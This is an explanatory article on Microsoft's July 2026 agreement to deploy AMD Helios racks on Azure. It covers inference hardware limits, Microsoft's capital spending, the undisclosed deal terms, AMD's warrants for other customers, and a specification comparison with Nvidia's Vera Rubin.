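# Microsoft's AI accelerator sourcing and the July 2026 AMD Helios deal for Azure

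## Background: AI accelerators and what Microsoft spends on them

Microsoft sells computing power through its cloud service, Azure, and a growing part of that business is running AI models on chips called AI accelerators. Microsoft buys these chips from Nvidia and AMD, rents more Nvidia chips from other data-centre operators, and designs its own Maia family. On 20 July 2026 AMD (2026) announced that Microsoft would deploy Helios, AMD's new rack-sized machine, to run large models on Azure. Nvidia has been the dominant supplier until now, so the agreement is relevant to how far Microsoft and the other hyperscalers (companies that run cloud data centres on the largest scale) are becoming less dependent on it.

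### What an accelerator does

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and rules for combining them with a text. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the text and adds up the results, billions of times. Most of these multiplications are independent of one another, so a chip can do many at once. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has relatively few powerful cores suited to varied tasks, while an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first built to draw images, a task that uses similar arithmetic. Google's TPU and Microsoft's Maia were designed for AI from the start. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that GPUs still bring in roughly 80% of accelerator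 revenue.

Accelerators are used for training and inference. In training, the computer produces a model by going through an enormous body of text, predicting each next token (a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word), measuring the error and adjusting the model's weights to reduce it. This takes weeks. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. The weights no longer change, but every request takes computing time, and someone is usually waiting for the reply. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, argue that the cost of inference determines whether AI is economically viable. Microsoft intends to use its Helios racks for inference.

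### Why memory limits inference

Inference has two phases. In the first, prefill, the accelerator processes the user's whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy, much as training does. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, it must read the model's weights from memory again.

Reading the weights takes far longer than the arithmetic. LLaMA-3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Each new token needs about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations. An accelerator that does 2,500 trillion operations a second and reads 8 terabytes a second from its memory, roughly the figures for a recent GPU, would take 0.06 milliseconds for the arithmetic and 17.5 milliseconds for the reading.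 It could therefore produce at most 57 tokens a second for a single user, and its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling its memory bandwidth would make it almost twice as fast, while doubling its arithmetic speed would hardly help.

Engineers express this limit with the roofline model:

achievable speed = min(P, B × I)

Here P is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations it does for each byte it reads. In the example, I is 1. If each weight were stored in one byte, I would be about 2, the figure in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026). The chip would need an I of P/B, a little over 300, to keep its arithmetic units fully occupied.

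Operators close part of the gap by batching, which means serving many users together so that one reading of the weights yields a token for each of them. Batching helps less with the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that the accelerator keeps separately for each conversation and reads again at every step. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache of LLaMA-3 70B takes 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for one of about 128,000, so four of the longer conversations need more memory than the model itself. Memory capacity therefore limits how many people an accelerator can serve at once, and bandwidth limits how fast they get their answers. Newer models increase the demand for both. Many consist of numerous sub-networks ("experts"), all of which must sit in memory although only a few work on any one token, and reasoning models write long chains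 of intermediate text before they answer.

This is why suppliers advertise the memory of their accelerators as prominently as their arithmetic speed. Accelerators usually use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and mounted beside the processor, with a very wide connection to it. A stack of first-generation HBM moved 128 gigabytes a second, and a stack of HBM4, the 2026 generation, moves about 2,000. Arithmetic speed has still grown faster than bandwidth. Ma and Patterson report that, on one standard measure, it rose 80-fold for Nvidia GPUs between 2012 and 2022, while bandwidth rose 17-fold. The price of a gigabyte of HBM rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025. HBM is also scarce, and Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the shortage will last at least until the end of 2027.

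### From single chips to whole racks

Before large language models, inference in a data centre usually ran on one chip. The largest models are now too large for one chip, so several accelerators each hold part of the weights and exchange results for every token they produce. These messages are small and very frequent, so during decode, keeping delays short matters more than how much data a link can carry.

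Suppliers have responded by connecting more accelerators through fast links, which form a scale-up network. According to *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026), these links have about ten times the bandwidth of the ordinary data-centre network, and the number of GPUs they connect has grown from 8 in one server to 72 in a full rack, with plans for 1,152. Every pair of GPUs in the scale-up network has a direct path of the same speed. A separate scale-out network joins racks into a cluster, and the speed between two GPUs communicating over it varies with the route and other traffic.

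Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a current example of such a rack-scale system. According to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), it has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs on 18 trays, another 9 trays of switches, and liquid cooling throughout. Each GPU can exchange up to 1.8 terabytes a second with the others. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) describes links at that speed as behaving like one large memory rather than a network. Helios, which also has 72 GPUs, is AMD's first machine of this type. "You have to design the rack as an integrated system," Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said at its launch, as reported in Constellation Research's *AMD makes case for integrated Helios AI stack with new GPUs, CPUs* (2026). Microsoft cannot put AMD GPUs in an Nvidia rack, so it chooses between the two a rack at a time, along with the processors, switches and cooling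 that each design requires.

### Why the industry counts in gigawatts

Companies now describe large deployments in gigawatts, or billions of watts, more often than in number of chips. AMD's agreement with the AI company Anthropic, for instance, covers up to 2 gigawatts of AMD GPUs. Chip counts are hard to compare because a new generation arrives every year and one supplier's chip does several times the work of another's. Power is a more reliable measure because each site has a fixed supply, which limits what the operator can run there. Memory also affects power use, since fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes hundreds of times more energy than calculating with it.

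Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres, compares a site of more than one gigawatt to a mid-sized city such as San Diego. The largest planned site that Epoch AI (2026) has found is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. That figure covers only the computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%, and GPUs account for only about 40% of an AI data centre's power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. An announced "one gigawatt" can therefore mean quite different numbers of accelerators, depending on what the companies have included. Microsoft (2026) reported on its July earnings call that it had added another gigawatt in three months and expected to roughly double its total capacity in two years.

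### Microsoft's three sources

Most of Microsoft's accelerators are Nvidia GPUs, some in its own data centres and some in capacity leased from other operators. AMD is the second source, and Microsoft's own Maia chips are the third. Microsoft presented Maia 100, its first AI accelerator, on 15 November 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *First dedicated AI accelerators and in-house Arm processors unveiled for Microsoft Azure*, 2023), and Maia 200 and Maia 300 have followed. Microsoft wanted more than one supplier well before the Helios agreement. At the Maia 100 launch it also announced new Nvidia and AMD machines for Azure, and Scott Guthrie, the head of its cloud business, gave "diversify our supply chain" as one reason for working on every layer of the hardware.

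Microsoft has used AMD chips to run leading models since at least 2024. In May of that year, Azure made virtual machines with AMD's MI300X accelerator generally available. Each had eight of the chips and 1.5 terabytes of HBM. Charest (2024), in *Introducing the new Azure AI infrastructure VM series ND MI300X v5*, presented memory as the main selling point because it lets a larger model fit on fewer GPUs. Microsoft also used the machines for its own services. AMD (2024) reported that they ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models that Microsoft offered through Azure, and Microsoft's Copilot assistant ran on them too. Hugging Face, which distributes open models, moved its models over within a month.

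Both companies claimed leading performance for the price, but their announcements gave no figures for a comparison with Nvidia. Supply seems to have been modest. Azure offered the machines in two regions, Canada Central and Sweden Central, and two customers commented on Charest's post that Microsoft had turned down their requests because of high demand. A few comments are weak evidence of volume, but Azure was running some of the most demanding models of the day on AMD hardware two years before it ordered Helios.

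### What Microsoft spends

Microsoft's revenue was $92.3 billion in the first quarter of its fiscal 2027, the three months to 30 September 2026, according to its *FY27 Q1* release. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, told analysts that capital expenditure was $45.2 billion (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). This is the money spent on lasting assets such as buildings and machines, and it was equal to almost half of revenue. Hood said roughly three quarters went on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs, and the rest on long-lived ones such as data-centre buildings. She expected capital expenditure of more than $50 billion in the following quarter.

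The share of short-lived assets has risen quickly. The figures for the same quarter of 2025 come from Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm that follows the company. The dollar amounts in the last column were calculated by multiplication.

| Quarter | Capital expenditure | Share on short-lived assets | Implied amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $34.9 billion | about half | about $17 billion |
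| April–June 2026 | $41 billion | about two thirds | about $27 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $45.2 billion | about three quarters | about $34 billion |

Spending on this class of equipment has roughly doubled in a year, but the number of chips may not have, because Hood's figure includes higher prices for memory and storage. An accounting change also explains part of the rise in chips' share of capital expenditure. In July 2026 Microsoft began to assume that its data centres last 25 years instead of 15. If a lease covers most of a building's life, it counts as a purchase and its full value enters capital expenditure on the day it begins; otherwise it counts as rent. With longer assumed lives, more of Microsoft's new data-centre leases count as rent, so chips make up a larger share of the capital expenditure that remains.

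Reports of the October results also mention about $170 billion for the year. Hood's remarks and Herrera (2026), *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, both make clear that this means calendar 2026, not fiscal 2027, which runs to June 2027. In July, Hood had expected Microsoft to spend about $175 billion in calendar 2026, and more than $50 billion in the quarter for which it then reported $45.2 billion. She attributed both shortfalls to other operators' delays in delivering capacity that Microsoft had arranged to lease. Much of that capacity should now arrive in the first half of 2027, so the lower figure does not indicate a decision to spend less. By Herrera's count, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, and Microsoft's share is a little under a quarter.

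Microsoft does not publish how it divides this money among Nvidia, AMD and the chips it designs itself. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, named all three on the October call but gave no amounts. Microsoft's accounts group accelerators under "short-lived assets" with ordinary processors and the memory and storage that go with them, so the $34 billion is at best an upper limit on what Microsoft spent on accelerators of its own in the quarter. AMD's announcement of the Helios agreement does not include the number of racks or the price.

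Microsoft has been clearer about its shortage. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Hood said in October, and in July she had called the imbalance relatively extreme. Azure's revenue grew 48% in the quarter despite the late deliveries, partly because engineers got more work out of existing machines and Microsoft sold the capacity this freed. Anthropic alone has committed to buying at least $44.9 billion of computing from Microsoft between November 2026 and May 2033.

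While accelerators are scarce, Microsoft can buy from AMD without buying less from Nvidia. It can take everything Nvidia will deliver, add AMD's racks and still fall short of demand, so its orders from both can grow in the same year. Where electricity or finished buildings are scarcer than chips, a Helios rack takes a place that an Nvidia rack could have had, and Microsoft has to choose between them. A fall in demand would show more about which supplier it prefers, because it would have to decide whose orders to cut first. Hood pointed out in July that GPUs and CPUs have relatively short lead times, so Microsoft could slow its purchases if the market turned.

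## What Microsoft and AMD agreed in July 2026

AMD and Microsoft each announced the agreement on 20 July 2026. It covers AMD's Helios racks, two new types of Azure machine that run on AMD's CPUs, and networking chips. AMD (2026) focused on Helios and described the agreement as an expansion of a long-standing partnership. Scott Guthrie's announcement for Microsoft was mostly about the two types of CPU machine. The companies' accounts differ in a few places, and neither company disclosed how much hardware Microsoft will take.

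### Helios racks for inference

Microsoft will use Helios to run frontier models, the most capable models of the day. AMD expects the racks to serve Microsoft, its AI company customers, and Azure's AI services for businesses. Businesses that do not want to manage the machines can run their models through Foundry Managed Compute, part of Azure's platform for AI applications.

Customers will also be able to rent the hardware as a virtual machine called ND MI455X v7. A virtual machine is a share of a physical computer that the customer can use as if it were a separate one. The name follows the pattern of the ND MI300X v5 of 2024. Guthrie wrote that Microsoft designed the new machine for reasoning, search and agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps. He gave detailed specifications for the CPU machines but none for this one, so it is unclear how many of a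 rack's 72 accelerators a customer can rent as one machine.

AMD wrote in its release that developers of frontier models can now train and serve them on AMD-powered infrastructure on Azure, whereas Microsoft's Guthrie described Helios only as a system for inference. AMD was probably referring to its hardware on Azure in general, since Helios had not started shipping and AMD had stated earlier in the release that the Azure deployment would use it for inference. CPUs also contribute to training, for instance by preparing the data.

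The hardware does not impose this limit, since AMD sells Helios for both training and inference. In AMD's announcement of its partnership with Anthropic, Anthropic's head of computing, Tom Brown, said the company was optimising its AMD capacity for training and serving its Claude models. Microsoft has so far given Helios a narrower role than Anthropic has, so the agreement offers little evidence of an alternative to Nvidia for training on Azure.

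### The CPU machines and networking chips

Both CPU machines use Venice, the sixth generation of AMD's EPYC server processors. Microsoft designed HDv2 with AMD for the work that supports a model, which includes cleaning and sorting training data, running searches, and executing the code that agents write. CPUs also do much of the work in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. If the CPUs are too slow, expensive accelerators sit idle.

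An HDv2 machine has nearly 500 processor cores, 4 terabytes of memory, 32 terabytes of local storage and a 400-gigabit-per-second network connection. The largest Venice processor has 256 cores, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), the release for its July product launch. One HDv2 machine therefore probably takes up almost all of a server with two of these processors.

Microsoft intends HXv2 mainly for chip design. Engineers simulate a chip's circuits in software to find errors before the chip is made, and many of these simulations depend more on the speed of each core than on the number of cores. HXv2 therefore has only 176 cores, but they run at more than 5 gigahertz and have 50% more cache (a small, very fast memory on the processor) than its predecessor's cores. It comes with either nearly 2 or nearly 4 terabytes of ordinary memory. An 800-gigabit network lets several machines work on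 one large simulation, which also makes them suitable for scientific and engineering calculations. Microsoft named AMD as a leading customer of the existing HX series. AMD's engineers rent the machines to design EPYC processors and Instinct accelerators, the product line that includes the MI455X.

The networking part concerns Pensando, AMD's family of data processing units (DPUs), which handle network traffic and related tasks in place of the server's CPU. AMD announced that Azure was deploying these chips in the network behind its AMD accelerators and in some other Azure services. The companies are also integrating AMD's technology with Azure Boost, Microsoft's system for moving networking and storage work off the CPU. AMD expects this to improve networking across Azure's whole fleet, including machines not used for AI. Guthrie did not mention Pensando, and his text mentioned Azure Boost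 only as HDv2's network connection.

Microsoft's dependence on Nvidia is hard to measure from its spending with AMD because that spending includes CPUs and DPUs. Microsoft could buy many more Venice CPUs without replacing any Nvidia GPUs, and some of those CPUs would prepare data for Nvidia machines. AMD's accounts also combine sales of accelerators, server CPUs and DPUs in one Data Center segment, according to its report for the quarter to 27 June (AMD, 2026).

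### What the companies did not disclose

AMD wrote that Microsoft would deploy Helios "at scale" but attached no number to the phrase. The companies did not publish:

- the number of racks or accelerators, or their power in gigawatts
- the price or total value
- the Azure regions that will receive the racks
- the length of the agreement, or whether it extends to AMD's later accelerators
- how much of the purchase is binding
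- any exclusive rights or minimum share of Microsoft's purchases

An AMD spokesman declined to give Harris (2026) the deal's scale or financial terms for *AMD Expands Microsoft Foothold With New Azure AI Deal*, and a Microsoft spokesperson referred him to the two announcements. AMD (2026) listed the agreement among the highlights of its second-quarter results on 4 August, but repeated the July description without adding a volume.

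Microsoft has clearly not promised to use AMD exclusively, since Guthrie described a mixture of partners' hardware and Microsoft's own chips. The larger problem is that AMD's public description of the deal gives no volume and would fit either a few dozen Helios racks or several thousand. A few dozen would give Microsoft experience with Helios and leverage in negotiations with Nvidia, while several thousand would handle a significant part of Azure's workload.

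### AMD's other Helios contracts

AMD has disclosed more about its deals with other customers. On 22 July, two days after the Microsoft announcement, it published a maximum volume and a start date for Anthropic. It had already given figures for OpenAI, Meta and the cloud company Oracle.

| Customer | Volume | Planned start | Shares or investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Not disclosed | Second half of 2026 | None mentioned |
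| OpenAI | 6 gigawatts | First gigawatt from second half of 2026 | Warrant, with terms similar to Meta's |
| Meta | 6 gigawatts, of which the first is binding | First gigawatt from second half of 2026 | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Anthropic | Up to 2 gigawatts | First gigawatt from first half of 2027 | AMD to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic |
| Oracle | Initially 50,000 accelerators | Third quarter of 2026 | None mentioned |

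The OpenAI and Oracle figures come from AMD's results for the third quarter of 2025 (AMD, 2025). Oracle is the closest parallel to Microsoft because it also intends to rent the machines to its cloud customers. At 72 accelerators a rack, Oracle's first order comes to nearly 700 racks. Meta will use its racks for its own work, with a version of the accelerator that AMD is adapting to Meta's models.

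Microsoft's order may be small, since AMD would have wanted to advertise a large one. But Microsoft may also have insisted on keeping its size confidential, because an exact figure would help Nvidia in its negotiations with Microsoft.

On AMD's earnings call of 3 November, an analyst asked about roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD deployments planned for 2027 (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). The first gigawatt each for OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic already adds up to that amount. Some of that hardware should arrive in 2026 and some may slip into 2028, which leaves room for other customers, but probably not for several gigawatts at Microsoft.

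This estimate assumes that the contracts do not overlap, which is uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic run models in other companies' data centres, and Anthropic is a large Azure customer. A rack that Microsoft buys and rents to Anthropic could count towards both companies' deployments. When an analyst asked about overlap in February, Lisa Su said there was none between the Meta and OpenAI contracts. AMD did not address overlap in its Microsoft announcement. If the racks do overlap, adding AMD's contracts together would overstate its total sales, and Microsoft's share could be larger than estimated from the 2027 figures.

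The published gigawatt totals are also less firm than they look. Meta made a binding commitment to only the first of its six gigawatts, according to AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator. Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, expected the Meta contract to bring in tens of billions of dollars per gigawatt. Yet AMD reported that the undelivered part of its contracts of more than a year was only $222 million at the end of June. That figure excludes contracts expected to last a year or less, so customers probably turn their long-term plans into firm orders in shorter steps. Even if AMD had published a total for Microsoft, much of it might not have been binding.

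### How the warrants work

A warrant gives its holder the right to buy new shares from a company at a fixed price. Meta's warrant lets it buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each if it meets certain conditions. AMD's shares closed at $503.57 on the day of the Microsoft announcement, so Meta would be getting the shares almost free.

According to AMD's filing, the shares vest in blocks, meaning that Meta gains the right to them in stages. Meta earns the first block when AMD has shipped one gigawatt of accelerators, and must buy six gigawatts to earn them all. For each block, AMD's share price must also reach a certain level, which rises to $600 for the last one. Before it can use the shares it has earned, Meta must meet further technical and commercial conditions, which AMD has not published in detail. The warrant expires in February 2031.

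If Meta meets every condition, it will pay $1.6 million for shares worth at least $96 billion at the $600 threshold. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost, because each then owns a smaller part of the company. AMD had about 1.63 billion shares in the second quarter of 2026, so Meta's warrant alone would add almost 10%. Changes in the warrants' value also had a large effect on AMD's reported profit in the third quarter, though not on its cash, according to Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese account of the November earnings call.

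Analysts questioned the arrangement as soon as AMD announced it. On AMD's 24 February call (AMD, 2026), Vivek Arya of Bank of America valued the shares at roughly $30 billion and asked why AMD needed to give them away if its product was good. Timothy Arcuri of UBS thought the terms sounded the same as OpenAI's, including the share prices, and wondered whether Amazon or another large buyer would now demand them too. Su answered that Meta was helping to shape AMD's hardware and software as well as buying a lot of it. She did not think every customer for this generation of accelerators had Meta's "size and scale", and said only a handful of companies were deploying at that level.

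Microsoft is certainly one of that handful by total purchases, though perhaps not by purchases from AMD. It probably did not receive a warrant. Neither company mentioned one in July, and AMD mentioned none when it described the agreement again in August. AMD had announced Meta's warrant together with the contract and reported it to the regulator one day after issuing it. It would have had to disclose a grant of similar size to Microsoft. The lack of an announcement does not rule out a discount or rebate, since the companies could keep either confidential.

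If Microsoft did buy without a warrant, its order is better evidence of demand for Helios than a contract of equal size with Meta or OpenAI. Their warrants give those two companies a financial reason to buy AMD's accelerators beyond what the machines can do, and that reason grows stronger as they approach the next block of shares. AMD has also committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, but it did not announce a schedule linking that investment to the number of gigawatts Anthropic buys. How the warrants change the effective price of a rack depends on AMD's share price.

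### Delivery

There was disagreement in February 2026 about whether Helios would be late. On the call about the Meta contract, Su said AMD remained on track to begin production shipments in the second half of the year. The racks were still in validation, with engineers checking whether the hardware and software worked together, and AMD had not yet sent samples to customers. It had only a few months to get from there to mass production of the first rack-scale machine it would sell.

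AMD gave the same date for Microsoft in July. Three days after the Microsoft announcement, AMD launched Helios and said it was in production. According to the launch release, Meta had begun testing its workloads on Helios racks, and OpenAI expected to bring its first racks online in the fourth quarter, with more to follow throughout 2027. AMD listed Microsoft as a customer but did not describe the state of Microsoft's deployment.

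The most specific news about Microsoft came on 3 November, when Su told analysts that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had "brought their first Helios racks online quickly", as Kovar reported. She said AMD had started shipping the MI455X in volume during the third quarter, which ended on 26 September. She also said customers were running their latest models on the racks and that performance was very strong.

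This bears out AMD's date for the first shipments, but it is weaker evidence about volume, because a supplier can ship its first racks on time and still take much longer than planned to produce thousands. According to Eastmoney's account of the call, Su said production was at an early stage and expected Helios deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter, when server makers such as Dell and HPE would begin shipping their own versions.

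AMD's revenue forecast gives a rough idea of the quantities. AMD expected total revenue to rise from $13.4 billion in the third quarter to about $17 billion in the fourth. If a gigawatt of accelerators costs at least $10 billion, that $3.6 billion increase corresponds to at most about a third of a gigawatt, which at least five large customers would have to share. The amount could be higher if sales of PC chips or older accelerators fall at the same time. Still, Microsoft is unlikely to have more than a small fraction of its capacity on Helios by the end of 2026.

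A rack that is online may still be running tests, or serving Microsoft's own products before outside customers can pay to use it. Su had counted Meta among the customers with racks online, but *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑* (박, 2026) cites a Reuters report from November that Meta was testing early Helios systems. Her statement about Microsoft does not specify which stage its racks had reached.

In July, Microsoft called the Helios machine and the two CPU machines, HDv2 and HXv2, "upcoming" and gave no dates. Su said in November that cloud companies were installing Venice processors that quarter and planned to offer machines based on them in early 2027. She was speaking of cloud companies in general, but HDv2 and HXv2 both use Venice, so customers can probably expect them around then.

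## How a Helios rack works and how it compares with Nvidia's

Helios has the same basic design as Nvidia's rack-scale machines, and its direct competitor is Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB300 NVL72. On paper, Helios has 50% more accelerator memory and somewhat more arithmetic speed. Nvidia has more experience with rack-scale systems, since AMD's earlier AI systems connected only eight GPUs.

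### From a prompt to an answer

A Helios rack has 18 compute trays, each with one Venice CPU and four MI455X accelerators. A user's request goes first to one of the CPUs, which converts the text into tokens, groups the request with others and sends the batch to the accelerators.

The MI455X accelerators hold the model. Each one reads its 432 gigabytes of HBM4 at 23.3 terabytes a second, according to *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026). The chip also has a 192-megabyte cache that is more than twice as fast, which saves time when several parts of the chip need the same data. A large model's weights are thousands of times bigger than this cache, so the chip must still fetch them from HBM for every step of the answer.

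Operators spread a large model over many accelerators. In *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) use the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 256 experts in each of its expert layers. If eight GPUs share the model, each holds 32 experts per layer. With 64 GPUs, each holds only four, which leaves more memory for users' conversations. But the GPUs must also communicate more, because they have to send every token to the GPUs that hold its experts and then collect the results.

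Prefill and decode, the two phases of inference, put different loads on this hardware. If each weight takes half a byte, a Helios rack must do about 430 multiplications and 430 additions with each weight it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with about 450 of each for Nvidia's rack. A prompt of several thousand tokens easily provides that much work, so arithmetic speed limits prefill. Memory bandwidth limits decode unless the rack serves hundreds of users at once. Mixture-of-experts models need even more users at once, since each expert processes only some of the tokens.

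Many operators therefore run the phases on separate groups of accelerators. One group reads the prompt and passes the key-value cache, the stored context of the conversation, to another group that writes the answer. Shan and colleagues estimate that the cache for a DeepSeek-R1 prompt of 8,192 tokens takes up 290 megabytes. An MI455X could send it to another MI455X in the same rack in about 0.2 milliseconds, or to one in a different rack in about 1.5 milliseconds. Either delay is acceptable because the transfer happens only once per request. Experts exchange data many times for every token, so they need the faster network inside the rack.

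### The two networks

Helios uses UALink over Ethernet for the scale-up network inside the rack, according to the data sheet that AMD (2026) published in July, though press accounts have differed on which network uses it. Between racks, Helios uses standard Ethernet that follows the specifications of the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group.

UALink is an open standard that lets accelerators read and write one another's memory directly. Helios sends this traffic through ordinary Ethernet switches because suitable UALink switches are not ready. Every GPU connects to all 12 switches in the rack, so data passes through only one switch between any two GPUs. The switches are Broadcom's Tomahawk 6. Shan and colleagues point out that no other company sells a fast enough switch, so AMD depends on Broadcom for a central part of the rack. They also calculate that 80 of the 512 lanes on each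 switch go unused because the switch was not designed for 72 GPUs. Nvidia makes its own switches to fit its rack exactly.

The published speeds of this network are confusing because writers use different units for the same links. Each MI455X has 72 lanes of 200 gigabits a second, which total 14.4 terabits. That equals 1.8 terabytes a second in one direction, or 3.6 in both. AMD adds up both directions for all 72 GPUs to get its figure of 260 terabytes a second. Nvidia also counts both directions, so the two companies' totals are comparable.

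Decode needs short delays as well as high bandwidth. Shilov (2026), in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects*, warned that Ethernet's drawbacks could limit performance. AMD's data sheet does not resolve this concern because it gives no figure for delay.

In the configuration that Shan and colleagues expect most buyers to choose, each GPU has two network cards, each carrying 800 gigabits a second. This makes the network between racks about nine times slower per GPU than the network within a rack. AMD's headline figure of 43 terabytes a second per rack requires three cards per GPU. With two, the total falls to about 29, which is less than Nvidia's 32.4.

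With thousands of connections in each rack, some will fail. AMD designed the network to route data around faults automatically. AMD says losing one link reduces bandwidth by about 3%, losing one switch by about 8%, and losing a tray of two switches by about 17%. These figures match the share of the hardware that has failed, so they describe how the design should perform, not measured performance. An operator can also divide the rack into isolated groups of four to 72 GPUs, so that if a GPU fails, only the work in its group has to restart. Microsoft could use such groups to rent out part of a rack, but it has not announced plans to do so.

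### Specifications side by side

The Helios figures below come from AMD's specifications, except for the total for two network cards, which follows from Shan and colleagues' description. The Vera Rubin figures, except for power, come from Nvidia's current published specifications. FP4 and FP8 are arithmetic with four-bit and eight-bit numbers, and a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.

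| Per rack, unless stated | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 MI455X | 72 Rubin |
| CPUs | 18, with up to 256 cores each | 36, with 88 cores each |
| HBM4 capacity | 31.1 TB | 20.7 TB |
| HBM4 bandwidth | 1,670 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s |
| CPU memory | Up to 36 TB | Up to 54 TB |
| FP4, dense | 2,900 petaflops | 2,520 petaflops |
| FP4, sparse | None listed | 3,600 petaflops |
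| FP8, dense | 1,400 petaflops | 1,260 petaflops |
| Scale-up bandwidth, both directions | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s |
| Scale-out bandwidth, both directions | 43 TB/s with three cards per GPU, 29 with two | 32.4 TB/s |
| Maximum power per accelerator | 2,500 watts | 2,300 watts (press report) |

The two FP4 rows explain why AMD advertises a 15% lead in FP4 even though Nvidia publishes a higher figure for its rack, a discrepancy that TechRadar's *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute* noted in July. Nvidia's 3,600 petaflops is a sparse figure, which assumes that the chip can skip some multiplications because the numbers involved are zero. A dense figure counts only the multiplications that the chip carries out. AMD compared its dense figure with Nvidia's dense figure, which is the fairer comparison for a model without many zeros that the chip can skip.

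The companies' four-bit formats also differ. Four bits can represent few values, so both formats divide numbers into blocks and store a scale for each one. AMD's figure is for MXFP4, which has one scale for every 32 numbers, while Nvidia's NVFP4 has one for every 16 and is more accurate. Shan and colleagues found code showing that the MI455X can also calculate directly in NVFP4, so Microsoft may not have to convert models that developers prepared for Nvidia.

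AMD made its comparisons before Nvidia changed its specifications. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported the change on 31 October, and PCWPlus.hu's *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* listed the old and new figures. Nvidia cut the rack's memory bandwidth from 1,580 to 1,400 terabytes a second and its scale-up bandwidth from 260 to 216. It raised scale-out bandwidth from 28.8 to 32.4 and did not change memory capacity or arithmetic speed. AMD's lead in memory bandwidth has grown from 6% to about 20%, and it now leads in scale-up bandwidth, where the racks had been tied. Its claimed 50% lead in scale-out bandwidth has shrunk to about a third and applies only to buyers who install the third network card.

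AMD and Nvidia reached similar memory bandwidths in different ways. AMD put 12 stacks of HBM4 on each accelerator and ran them at a moderate speed. Nvidia used eight stacks and asked its suppliers for memory about 40% faster than AMD's, well beyond the original HBM4 standard. Shan and colleagues wrote in July that the suppliers had finally overcome the resulting problems. Nvidia's lower memory figure in October suggests that they had not done so completely, though memory supply would not explain why Nvidia also cut the scale-up network.

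The power figures are the least certain in the table. Rubin's comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, and neither company's specifications give a total for the rack. At full load, the accelerators alone would need 180 kilowatts in Helios and about 166 in Vera Rubin. Nvidia's specifications list 40,000 GPUs for a 100-megawatt site, or 2,500 watts per GPU including its share of CPUs, switches and cooling. That is so close to the reported maximum for the GPU alone that Nvidia probably does not expect all the GPUs to draw their maximum at once. If the press report is right, an MI455X uses up to 9% more power than a Rubin for 15% more dense arithmetic and about 20% more memory bandwidth. That would be a small advantage for AMD where electricity limits how much Microsoft can install.

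### What the larger memory allows

A model with one trillion weights takes up 0.5 terabytes at four bits per weight. That is too much for a single accelerator from either company but a very small part of a rack's memory. With the model loaded, a Helios rack has 30.6 terabytes left for the stored context of conversations, and a Vera Rubin rack has 20.2.

The number of conversations that fit depends on how the model stores its context. The table gives two cases, both for conversations of about 131,000 tokens. In the first, the model stores context as LLaMA-3 70B does, at 42.9 gigabytes per conversation. In the second, it stores context as compactly as DeepSeek-R1, which Shan and colleagues estimate needs about 4.6 gigabytes.

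| Stored context per conversation | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| 42.9 GB | About 710 conversations | About 470 |
| 4.6 GB | About 6,600 conversations | About 4,400 |

These are upper limits, because operators usually keep extra copies of some weights and the accelerators need working space. The ratio is still about three to two in both cases.

In the compact case, Helios could hold about 50% more conversations than Vera Rubin, but its maximum text output would be only about 20% higher, in line with its advantage in memory bandwidth. During decode, the accelerators read each active conversation's context again for every new token. With its memory full, a Helios rack would take about 18.5 milliseconds to read everything once, which limits each user to 54 tokens a second. A full Vera Rubin rack would take 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 67. Multiplying these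 rates by the number of conversations gives a maximum of 356,000 tokens a second for Helios and 294,000 for Vera Rubin.

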